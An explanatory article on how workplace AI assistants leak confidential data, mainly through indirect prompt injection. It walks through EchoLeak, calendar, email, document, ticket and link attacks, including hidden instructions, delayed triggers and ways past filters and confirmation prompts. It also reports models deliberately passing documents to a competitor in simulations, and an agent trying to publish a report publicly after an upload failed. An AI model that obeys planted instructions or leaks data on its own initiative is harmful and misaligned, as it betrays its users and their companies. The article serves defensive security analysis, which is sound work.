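# Data leaks through workplace AI assistants, and how they differ from influence on what staff believe

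## How an AI assistant reads company mail, files and calendars

A workplace AI assistant is a language-model product that can read a company's mail, files and calendars for an employee, and sometimes act on them. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Two widely used assistants are Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and Google's Gemini, which works inside Gmail, Docs and Drive. Both read messages from outside the company alongside its internal documents, so an outsider can sometimes steer them with text alone.

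Workplace AI assistants draw on most of what an office worker handles in a day. Microsoft lists emails, files, chats, meetings, people and projects among the work data that Copilot can use, and a Microsoft training page adds calendar events. Work IQ, the layer that connects Copilot to this data, is on by default for anyone with the Copilot add-on licence, but the employee can switch it off. Google's counterpart, Workspace Intelligence, dates from April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google's Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026). It searches Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat. Administrators can block any of the four, but even then an employee can ask about a file that is open on the screen or linked in the request.

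### From the request to the search

Suppose an employee types "summarise this week's messages about the merger". The model's training data contain nothing about this merger, so the product first searches company data and adds what it finds to the text given to the model. This step is called retrieval, though Microsoft calls it grounding. According to Microsoft's description of Copilot's architecture, the search goes through Microsoft Graph, the interface Microsoft's services use to access a company's stored data.

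Google's white paper *Workspace Intelligence* gives more detail. Software parses the request and plans which sources to search, which may include connected third-party services and the web. If the first results are thin, it searches again. It then scores and compresses the material, because fetching everything would overfill the model's input and slow the answer. A file the employee was reading five minutes earlier ranks higher. The system matches by meaning as well as by keyword. It turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, so a search for "Q3 revenue projections" can find a file titled "Fall Financial Estimates". The merger request can therefore bring in messages that never use the word "merger", or an email from someone the employee has never met, if its subject is close enough.

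The assistant searches with the employee's own permissions. Microsoft calls Copilot's results "security trimmed", meaning that they leave out anything the employee could not open directly. Google applies the same rule, and its *What controls Gemini's access to Workspace data* lists some cases where Gemini can access less than its user can, such as files whose owner has blocked downloading, copying and printing, and inboxes that a colleague has delegated to the user.

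These inherited permissions stop a junior employee from using the assistant to read the board's papers. Microsoft points out that they also limit what an outsider can gain, since an attacker who takes control of the assistant can reach only what its user can reach. If that user is on the deal team, however, the attacker can reach the whole merger file. The permission check also covers only whether the employee may read an item, so a stranger's email in the employee's own inbox passes it.

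The check also takes no account of who will receive the result. In *Position* (2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft describe Alice, who asks an assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob. The assistant may draw on documents that Alice may read and Bob may not, and it also reads Bob's email while drafting. They want retrieval to use only material that everyone in the exchange is entitled to see. Google has adopted a narrower restriction. When an employee works in a document that people outside the company can open, Gemini does not draw on the organisation's Drive and Gmail unless the employee changes the default setting.

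### What the model receives

The product now assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given to work from when it answers. For the merger request, this includes the vendor's standing instructions, the employee's sentence, the week's messages, perhaps a calendar entry for a meeting with the other side's lawyers, and the results of any tools. Only seven words of it come from the employee. The rest can be very long. *The life of a prompt* (Chilakapati and Camery, 2024) puts Gemini's capacity in 2024 at 2 million tokens (words and fragments of words), or about 3,000 pages.

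The context may also include assistant memory, the facts and preferences that the assistant keeps between conversations. Microsoft says that when this feature is on, Copilot automatically saves key information from chats, draws inferences from past conversations, and gathers "work insights" from emails, Teams chats and meeting transcripts. The employee can also add custom instructions.

Administrators have less control over this store than over ordinary mail. Microsoft still labels the feature a preview in its documentation, but leaves it on by default and keeps the memories in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it, so a wrong or planted entry could outlast the conversation that produced it. Administrators can search for and delete memories, but they cannot restrict what kind of information is saved, and the audit log does not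 record changes to memory. Google's white paper uses "memory" to mean a shorter-lived scratchpad of the employee's recent activity across applications.

### The answer, the screen and the tools

The model writes its summary from the context, and the product returns it to the application with citations that the employee can check. The application then displays the text as a formatted page, with links and sometimes images. In EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that has since been repaired, data could leave the company at this display stage, even though it looks like the least risky one. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the flaw.

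Some assistants can also call tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the context. Copilot Chat mostly drafts text and answers questions. Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft offers for longer tasks, can take many more actions. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* lists sending emails, scheduling meetings, posting in Teams and completing tasks in the employee's browser, on sites where the employee has already signed in. Cowork can also run on a schedule, for instance to prepare a briefing at nine every morning, so new mail may enter the context when nobody is using the computer.

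Before a sensitive action such as sending an email, Cowork shows an approval prompt and a preview of the message. The employee can approve once, cancel, or choose "Don't ask again", which skips the prompt for similar actions during the rest of the conversation. Google says that Gemini checks for threats before it performs an action, and excludes the suspect content or blocks the action if it finds any. Google also says that content leaves the organisation only when a user explicitly shares it. This describes how Gemini is meant to behave, and security researchers are concerned about attacks that make it behave differently.

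### One stream of text

An employee who asks an assistant about a stranger's email means the request as an instruction and the email only as material to read, but the model receives both as tokens in a single sequence. Developers mark the parts with role tags, which label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give system instructions priority over the user's messages. They also train it to use material from tools as information for its answer, without following any instructions in that material.

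Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels determine how a model represents text internally. They trained simple classifiers, or "role probes", on a model's internal activations as it processed identical passages under different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When they ran the probes on a conversation about gardening, style outweighed the tags. The probes scored passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning at 85 per cent with the correct tags, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. In another 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes measured least confusion about roles to 70 per cent where they measured most. The gardening test used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight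 model, so its percentages are a poor guide to Copilot or Gemini in particular, though Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models.

This weakness makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places instructions in content that an assistant will later read, so that it follows them as if they came from its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper showed that an attacker needs no access to the assistant, only a way to put text in material it will retrieve, such as a web page or an email.

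The experiments used Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search chatbot, and mock applications with simulated tools for mail, an address book and stored notes. In the mock applications, injected text spread from one mailbox to others and took effect again when the model reread its notes after a reset. On Bing Chat, it produced false summaries of search results. The products have since changed, but the paper's diagnosis that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions" still applies.

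### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers had already seen a similar fault in programs that use SQL, the language for sending commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, for example in the name field. A badly written program pastes the fragment into its own command, and the database runs it. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with marked gaps and supplies the values for those gaps separately. The database treats the values as data, whatever they contain, because the syntax already marks which part is the command.

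In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the remedy for SQL injection, so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. The post gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the tool to approve it. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line are both ordinary prose, and the model processes both in the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can mark outside text and warn the model about it, which helps, but such measures "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

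Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the difficulty in mathematical form. Imagine an ideal observer who examines one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether a trusted instruction or untrusted content produced it. (Untrusted content is text that someone outside the company, or without authority over the assistant, could have written.) If the two are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

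P = ½ (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two distributions of representations differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the observer is still wrong one time in twenty.

The overlap is certain at the model's input, because a word such as "you" has the same numerical representation in a system instruction as in a stranger's email. Deeper in the model, each representation also reflects the surrounding words. Pant and colleagues assume an overlap there without proving it, so their argument is weakest in the part of the model that determines its actions. Their result also covers only perfect prevention and does not estimate how often an attack would succeed. It does not apply where a program outside the model controls which actions are allowed.

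### Confidentiality and integrity

Computer security distinguishes between confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that data reaches only those entitled to it. The merger price should stay with the deal team, so it is a breach if a rival bidder gets it. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters data or decisions. If the contract gives 1 March as the closing date and a planted email causes the assistant's summary to give 1 April, that is a breach of integrity even though no data has left the company. Greshake and colleagues classed the false summaries in their study as an "integrity attack" for the same reason.

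Data exfiltration is a failure of confidentiality in which confidential data moves through the assistant to a party not entitled to it. Influence risk is the risk that an assistant's output changes what staff believe or decide in ways they would not endorse if they knew the cause. It mainly concerns integrity, and researchers study it through experiments on belief change.

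## What counts as data exfiltration through an assistant

An event counts as data exfiltration through an assistant if the data was confidential, something the assistant retrieved or did was one of the causes, and the data reached someone who was not entitled to it. This definition does not require anyone to have tried to steal the data, although the word "exfiltration" usually suggests theft. For example, it covers an assistant adding a confidential merger price to a routine email to a supplier.

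Confidential data can leak without any file moving. A rival bidder who reads a paraphrase of the merger file knows the price as well as one who holds the file. Leaks can also be partial. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested always-on agents such as OpenClaw, which run inside a user's own computing environment with standing access to files, passwords and outside services. They planted marked passwords and keys in each test workspace. In the tests of outgoing data, they gave the agent a score of

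S = 1 − Σ wₖLₖ

Here Lₖ is 1 if credential k appeared in any channel where it did not belong, and 0 otherwise. The weights wₖ add up to 1, and a database password has a higher weight than an application token. If the password had a weight of 0.4, an agent that leaked only the password would score 0.6.

The assistant is rarely the only cause of a leak. An outsider may have written the instruction, an administrator may have set loose permissions, and an employee may have pressed Send. A leak counts as exfiltration through the assistant if the data would not have reached that recipient without the assistant retrieving it or acting on it. When an employee pastes a secret into a public chatbot, the leak doesn't count, because the secret leaves the company before the chatbot does anything. The company's contract determines whether the chatbot's provider may keep the secret, but either way, limits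 on what the company's own assistant can retrieve or send would not have prevented the disclosure.

Whether sending data counts as a leak depends as much on the recipient as on the data. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that checks each action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check takes into account whether code is being uploaded to a public, private or trusted destination, since an upload that is routine for one destination can be a leak for another.

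### Scope violation and the confused deputy

EchoLeak, the repaired Copilot flaw, allowed leaks that fit the definition. An outsider could send an employee an email that later made Copilot put internal data into a request to the outsider's server. Itay Ravia's team at Aim Labs, a security research group, discovered the flaw. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) called the central fault an "LLM (large language model) scope violation", in which an attacker's instructions arrive in untrusted content and make the model use trusted data from elsewhere in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia regards this as a breach of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. On this view, an email from outside the company should not be able to control how the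 model uses internal data.

Ravia wanted a narrower term than "prompt injection" because narrow terms can lead to specific defences. The precedent was the buffer overflow, a class of faults in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows in the stack, one region of memory, they could build "stack canaries", which make most attacks on that region fail. Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", replied in a post with the same title that the problem was the old failure to consider where text came from, and needed no new name.

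Willison is right about the cause, but the new term, "scope violation", separates two kinds of harm. The planted instructions that made Bing Chat give false summaries were a prompt injection but not a scope violation, because they used no private data. The term adds less for data theft, because any theft by injected instructions involves a scope violation.

A scope violation can also happen without a leak. At one stage, Ravia's team could make Copilot misuse confidential data by writing it into the address of an image. Nobody outside received the data, because the browser refused to fetch images from addresses that were not on Microsoft's approved list. The team then found an approved Microsoft service that would pass the request on.

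The phrase "without the user's explicit consent" is harder to apply than it looks. An employee who asks for help answering a supplier's question about delivery dates wants the supplier's email to determine which internal records the assistant looks up. If the employee is asking about something else and the supplier's email prompts the same lookup, that is a violation. To detect scope violations, an engineer therefore has to know what the employee meant to allow, as well as where each piece of text came from.

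Ravia compared the assistant to a program with high privileges that a less privileged program uses to reach protected files. Security engineers call the privileged program a confused deputy. The term comes from a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, which *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, could write to its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

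The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, but no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it.

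This remedy is harder to use with an assistant than with the compiler, because the model composes its next request from what both the employee and an outsider provide, even though all its authority comes from the employee and the outsider supplies only text. Hardy's programmers knew which line of their code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right capability to each. A language model has no line of code that corresponds to "the part Bob asked for", so David C calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy".

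Niu and colleagues found that agents that send requests to other services use one set of credentials for all of them, so an email service cannot tell whether the user, an installed add-on or a stranger's document prompted a message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

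An assistant can misuse its access as a confused deputy without leaking data. In the Tymshare case, the loss was of integrity because the customer destroyed data without learning anything from it.

### The reply to Bob

The Alice and Bob example in the Microsoft paper on access control shows how little of a leak may be visible. Bob can send email to Alice but has no other access to her data. He emails her to suggest a meeting and asks her to propose a day. The email also contains an instruction, hidden from Alice, to look up a project's revenue and choose a date that matches the figure. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and proposes 7 May. The draft looks like an ordinary reply, so Alice sends it, and Bob learns the revenue from the date.

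This is data exfiltration under the definition, although the reply does not mention revenue. Alice reviewed and approved the message, but she could not consent to the disclosure because it was not visible to her. Bhatt and colleagues use the example to argue against three kinds of defence. A filter on incoming mail has to distinguish Bob's instruction from an identical question that Alice's manager might properly ask. A filter on outgoing text has only a date to check. A stricter design fixes the assistant's steps from Alice's request alone, so that Bob's email cannot add any, but the steps for drafting a reply already include a search and a message to Bob.

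They locate the fault earlier, at the point where the revenue figure enters the context of a message meant for Bob. They therefore apply their rule, participant-aware access control, before the model reads any retrieved material. If Alice is replying to Bob with Charlie copied, all three must be allowed to see that material. The assistant may ask for Alice's explicit consent to use something Bob cannot see if she reviews its drafts, but it must leave that material out if it sends messages by itself. The same rule covers documents with several authors, where Bob could plant an instruction in the shared text, wait for Alice to ask for a revision, and read the result.

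The rule's main strength as an analysis of the problem is that it applies whatever Bob intends. Suppose Bob is honest and asks only for a date, but the assistant adds the project's revenue because it seems relevant. The check would stop this leak as well as a deliberate one, because it depends on what Bob may read, regardless of what he wrote. The rule is most restrictive in correspondence with outsiders, who are entitled to almost nothing. An assistant that follows it strictly could include little company data in a reply to a customer unless Alice approved each item.

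### Leaks inside the company

Data can also leak to a colleague. Bhatt and colleagues cite a November 2024 news report that companies using Copilot had found it could let staff read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. This kind of exposure usually happens because a file's permissions are too broad. Anyone in the company could have opened the file, but hardly anyone knew it was there. An assistant that searches by meaning can bring it up in answer to an ordinary question about pay.

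Whether this is a leak depends on what "entitled" means. If it means that the system allows access, the assistant has done nothing wrong. But somebody may have set the permissions carelessly or never considered them, so a more useful standard is whether the company would say that this employee should see this file. By that standard the exposure, known as internal oversharing, is a leak, and the assistant helped to cause it by finding the file. Participant-aware access control would not catch it, because it checks the same mistaken permissions. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that companies must find and correct such errors separately.

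A company can also expose data to its own staff by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on internal documents. If those documents include pay policies, an employee outside the personnel department may learn the policies from the model's answers, even if the answers only paraphrase them. The model answers without retrieving a file, so no permission check takes place. Software that scans answers for sensitive patterns does not help much either, because it cannot detect whether a sentence derives from a document the employee is not allowed to read.

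Bhatt and colleagues propose letting an employee use a fine-tuned model only if that employee is entitled to read every document in its training data. They draw a graph with a line between each person and every document that person may read. A safe model is then a biclique, a set of people and a set of documents in which every person has a line to every document. A model for the whole company could be trained only on documents open to everyone, and adding a restricted document may shrink the group that can use the model. Finding the biclique with the most lines is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Microsoft's product for fine-tuning Copilot uses an approximation that takes each existing access list, collects the documents everyone on the list may read, and then adds anyone else who may read all of them.

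### Leaks without an attacker

Niu and colleagues included 22 tasks in which the user makes a reasonable request to send something out, such as emailing a debugging note, uploading a file to Google Drive or adding a row to a spreadsheet. Nobody has planted an instruction, but the material the agent sends contains plain-text passwords, which also end up in the agent's own activity log. In another 12 tasks, the agent reads a password for a legitimate job, such as repairing a database connection, and later in the same conversation copies it into an unrelated document, such as a guide for new staff.

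The study counts all of these as successful attacks, but some are not exfiltration under the definition used here. In 11 tasks, the user asks to see how a project is configured, and the agent displays the passwords in the chat. If the user already has a right to those passwords, they haven't reached the wrong person, though displaying them may be careless and the log may expose them later. The outgoing file is a leak if it goes to a customer, but probably not if it goes to the engineer who set the passwords. Across all 146 tasks on data crossing a boundary, the failure rate ranged from 4.8 to 67.8 per cent, depending on the model and the platform. Many of those tasks included hostile text, so the range does not measure how often data leaks by accident.

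An agent may also expose data by choosing an unsafe way to finish a task after a safe one fails. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. This was a near miss, because auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Claude was trying to finish the upload, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it meant to reveal the report.

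In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would leak data deliberately. In simulations of corporate espionage, it gave models access to a fictional company's confidential documents and an opportunity to pass them to a competitor, and some models did so although no user had told them to. Such a leak clearly meets the definition, since the assistant's action is the main cause and the competitor has no right to the documents. It resembles betrayal by an employee more than the mistake of a confused deputy. The simulations show that some models are capable of this choice, but not how often a workplace assistant would face such a situation or make the same choice.

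### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described a structure shared by many of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. When an assistant has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world, an attacker can use indirect prompt injection to make it fetch the private data and send it out. Willison listed 17 products, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which researchers had reported such attacks between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

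Workplace assistants have access to private data by design, but an attacker can also exploit a much smaller store of data. In July 2026, Willison's posts tagged "lethal-trifecta" described how the researcher Ayush Paul extracted a Claude user's name, home city and employer from the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, without using a mailbox. Anthropic has since closed that route.

Untrusted content is difficult to keep out because companies store so much of it as their own records. In ForcedLeak, a repaired flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, the instructions entered through a public sales enquiry form and were stored in the company's customer database. Software can be untrusted too. In the tests by Niu and colleagues, malicious plugins succeeded every time on the two platforms that load them, whichever model was in use, because the plugin's code runs without passing through the model.

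External communication includes more than sending email. When an assistant fetches a web page, the request reaches the page's owner and can carry data. In the example of Alice and Bob, the assistant doesn't need a tool that can reach the outside world, because Alice sends the message. A company that removes every such tool but lets employees send the assistant's drafts has not fully removed the external communication part of the trifecta.

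The argument also depends on the model obeying the planted instruction, and the most serious challenge to it is Anthropic's August 2026 report that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. A member of the Claude Code team suggested that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", but Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing it. Less than three weeks later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger of an attack that worked 80 per cent of the time.

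Even a high rate of resistance gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Willison originally wrote that an attacker can "easily" trick such a system. Better models make that less true, but theft is still possible. When an assistant combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, the company relies on the model and its filters to resist attackers who study them. If one of the three is really missing, an injected instruction may still succeed, but it cannot deliver private data to the attacker. Willison usually recommends removing the way to send data out, because this reduces the assistant's usefulness least. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT does this by limiting outgoing requests, though OpenAI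 says an injected instruction could still affect the accuracy of an answer.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's argument into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect injected instructions, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

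Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that a spammer tries to turn against its user. The developer could let the bot read mail only from trusted senders, so that the spammer's text never reaches it. The developer could also run the bot in a test environment with no private data, or let it read everything but send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Checking can fail, as in the example of Alice and Bob, where Alice checks the draft and the revenue figure still gets out. It is also tiring. In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests, and only 13.6 per cent refused it.

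The rule differs from the trifecta mainly by including the ability to change something. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition because the trifecta covers only data theft, while an injected instruction can also make an agent delete files or alter records. But the rule still allows an agent to combine untrustworthy input with the ability to make changes if it has no access to anything sensitive. Meta's diagram originally marked that combination as safe, and Willison, posting as simonw, objected that it can still do harm. Meta has since revised the diagram and presents the rule as a minimum.

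Counting properties within a session is also a problem for assistants with memory, because a new session is free of untrusted content only if nothing has carried over from an earlier one. Niu and colleagues tested this by having agents process outside documents, restarting them, and then making an innocent request. If an agent had saved a planted note to its memory, the note could still influence what it did after the restart.

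Both arguments concern attackers, so they have little bearing on leaks that happen without one. An assistant can leak an overshared personnel file without reading untrusted content or sending anything outside the company. The agent that emails a file full of passwords needs only private data and a way to send it, as does the one that publishes a report on a public site because an internal upload failed. Blocking outside communication would prevent these last two leaks, but screening out untrusted content would not. The Rule of Two allows an unsupervised agent to have both private data and a way to send it out. One of Meta's examples is a programming agent that works at speed on internal systems and reads only trusted sources. Meta states that the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

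## How outsiders' instructions reach the assistant

To steer a company's assistant, an outsider has to put text where the assistant will read it. Email, calendars and shared documents make this easy because companies use them to deal with customers, suppliers and other outsiders. A sales team, for example, has to accept email from people outside the company.

The content of an employee's calendar is untrusted even though the calendar is behind the company's login, because whoever sends an invitation writes its title and description. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and security agency, shares David C's doubt that developers can ever eliminate prompt injection, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*.

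### Email

Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send them a message. The assistant may read it, even if the employee has not opened it, when the employee asks about recent mail, when a search on another subject returns it, or when a scheduled task goes through the inbox.

An employee who opens the message may see nothing odd. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes instructions hidden as text in nearly the same colour as its background, or in characters that a model reads but many programs do not display. Attackers can also put instructions in images or audio if the model accepts them. Often they have little need to hide the instructions, because an employee who asks for a summary is trying to avoid reading the email.

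An email's subject line can be enough to carry an outsider's instructions to the assistant. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put instructions in the subject line of an email to their own Gmail account. When the user asked Gemini about recent mail, that subject line entered the assistant's context. The phone's browser later sent the subject line of a different email to a server that logged it.

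### Calendars

An invitation can appear on an employee's calendar before the employee accepts it. Google Calendar lets users choose whether to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting. Google warns that the "known senders" setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. That setting also gives little protection against a supplier or former colleague who has written before.

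Most of the experiments put the instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, a calendar agent, a component with access only to calendar tools, fetched the titles and passed them to the main model, which plans the work and calls the other agents. Google had designed this arrangement to contain attacks, so agents could not call one another and each kept its context private. But the main model needs an agent's output to answer the user, and that output included the planted title.

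The researchers wrote many of the instructions to take effect only when the user replied, for example by thanking Gemini. Brodt and colleagues explain that this delay bypasses a defence in which the assistant sets its plan before reading outside data. When the user replies, the assistant makes a new plan with the planted text still in its context.

The paper lists 14 scenarios. In the two closest to a company leak, the browser sent out the titles of six meetings in one test and the subject of an email in the other. Both required an Android phone, because they relied on Gemini's ability to open other apps there. The researchers also made Gemini delete a calendar event, open the windows of a flat and start a Zoom call that showed the user on video. They describe two of the scenarios, disinformation through memory and a computer worm, without demonstrating them. Their risk ratings, before any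 new defences, were:

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user; opening windows; stealing emails; a worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing |
| High | Abusive messages; turning on a boiler; switching lights; locating the user |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation through memory |

Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six marks from 0 to 3, and a higher mark means an easier attack. Nearly all the scenarios need an ordinary laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), no special moment (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine question from the victim (2). The score is therefore

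L = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". The paper says that 73 per cent of the threats are high-risk or worse, although its own list has ten out of 14, or 71 per cent.

This score measures how easy an attack is to try. None of the six marks covers how often Gemini followed the instructions, so "very likely" is a poor predictor of success. The ratings also concern private individuals, whereas a company would worry more about attacks involving meetings than about those involving the boiler.

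Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google extended its confirmation prompts to risky operations on Workspace data, between applications and on devices. It improved its detection of unsafe links and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It then reran the original attacks with variations and reported that the defences held. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the live product.

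The paper estimates that a full set of defences would cut the likelihood score to 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold at which an attack is no longer rated "unlikely". It rests on the researchers' judgement that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, expert skills and months of preparation, but later findings suggest that judgement was optimistic.

Confirmation prompts help only if users understand what they are approving. SafeBreach, the security firm where Yair works, found that an attacker could trick a Gemini user into saying yes. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, reports that the instructions entered through messaging notifications. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026), describes two versions of the attack, one with the real request in a language the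 user could not read and the other with it in a link that Gemini did not read aloud. SafeBreach told Google in August 2025, and Google improved its classifier in mid-November.

Another calendar attack got past Google's filtering with plainer language. Miggo Security, a firm that monitors applications for attacks, published details on 19 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). The researchers put instructions in the description of a calendar event, which an employee normally sees only after opening the event. The instructions had no effect until the employee asked Gemini an ordinary question about the schedule. Gemini then loaded the relevant events, summarised private meetings and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. The attacker could see that event in many company configurations,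 according to TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites*.

Google used a separate model to detect malicious instructions, but it missed these because they looked harmless (Dataconomy, *Miggo Security Bypasses Google Gemini Defenses Via Calendar Invites*, 2026). Employees ask for meeting summaries and new calendar entries every day, and the only thing wrong with these requests was who made them, as with Bob's email to Alice. Google has since fixed the flaw.

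### Shared documents

An outsider can put text in a company's document store by sharing a file with an employee or by editing one that both can open. The assistant reads the file when a search matches it or when the employee asks about it. The employee may see only one more title in a long list of shared files. Checking a file when it arrives offers limited protection, because an outsider with editing rights can change it later.

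GeminiJack is an exploit that Noma Security published on 8 December 2025. It affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's data, and Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud service for building search tools. An attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. The instructions took effect when an employee ran a routine search that brought up the planted item, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. The attacker could then obtain emails, calendar entries and documents.

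Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Noma regarded the weakness as architectural, and Google fixed it by changing how the two products work with their retrieval and indexing systems, where outside text joins internal data.

Noma calls GeminiJack a zero-click attack, meaning the victim only has to use the assistant as usual. A one-click attack also needs the victim to follow a link. The attacks by Nassi and colleagues are zero-click by the definition used here. The researchers called them "1/2-click" because the user has to ask about meetings or mail but probably does so several times a day.

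### Tickets, uploaded files and links

Other workplace tools also take in outsiders' text. Companies use Atlassian's Jira to track tasks and support requests, and customers can often file support tickets themselves. In June 2025 Willison discussed a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks in which an outsider put instructions in a ticket. When an employee used a connected AI tool on the ticket, the tool followed the instructions with the employee's privileges. It could then write internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

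Two security firms published separate findings about Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, in August 2026. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which an employee uploaded a guide containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo suggested changes to the tickets but also sent Jira and Confluence content to an outside server without asking for approval. If the employee reopened the chat later, they saw only the suggested changes.

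PromptArmor says that a support ticket, a web page or a connected third-party service could also have carried the instructions. Turning off web search for the whole organisation did not stop the attack, because Rovo could still use its tool for opening web pages. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May, followed up twice, and published on 5 August while Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a fix as of 8 August. It also questioned PromptArmor's "zero-click" label, since the victim has to give Rovo the file. Uploading a file is an ordinary use of an assistant, but an employee has more chance to be careful about a file than about an invitation that arrives unprompted.

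The second attack used a link instead of planted content. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) showed that a link to Rovo could carry a ready-made request, which ran when a signed-in employee clicked it. Rovo received the outsider's words as the employee's own request, so a rule against obeying retrieved material would not have covered them. It gave no warning that the request had come from a link. The researchers extracted Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content that included personal data. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July, before Varonis published it. Varonis had reported a similar weakness, Reprompt, in Microsoft's consumer Copilot in January.

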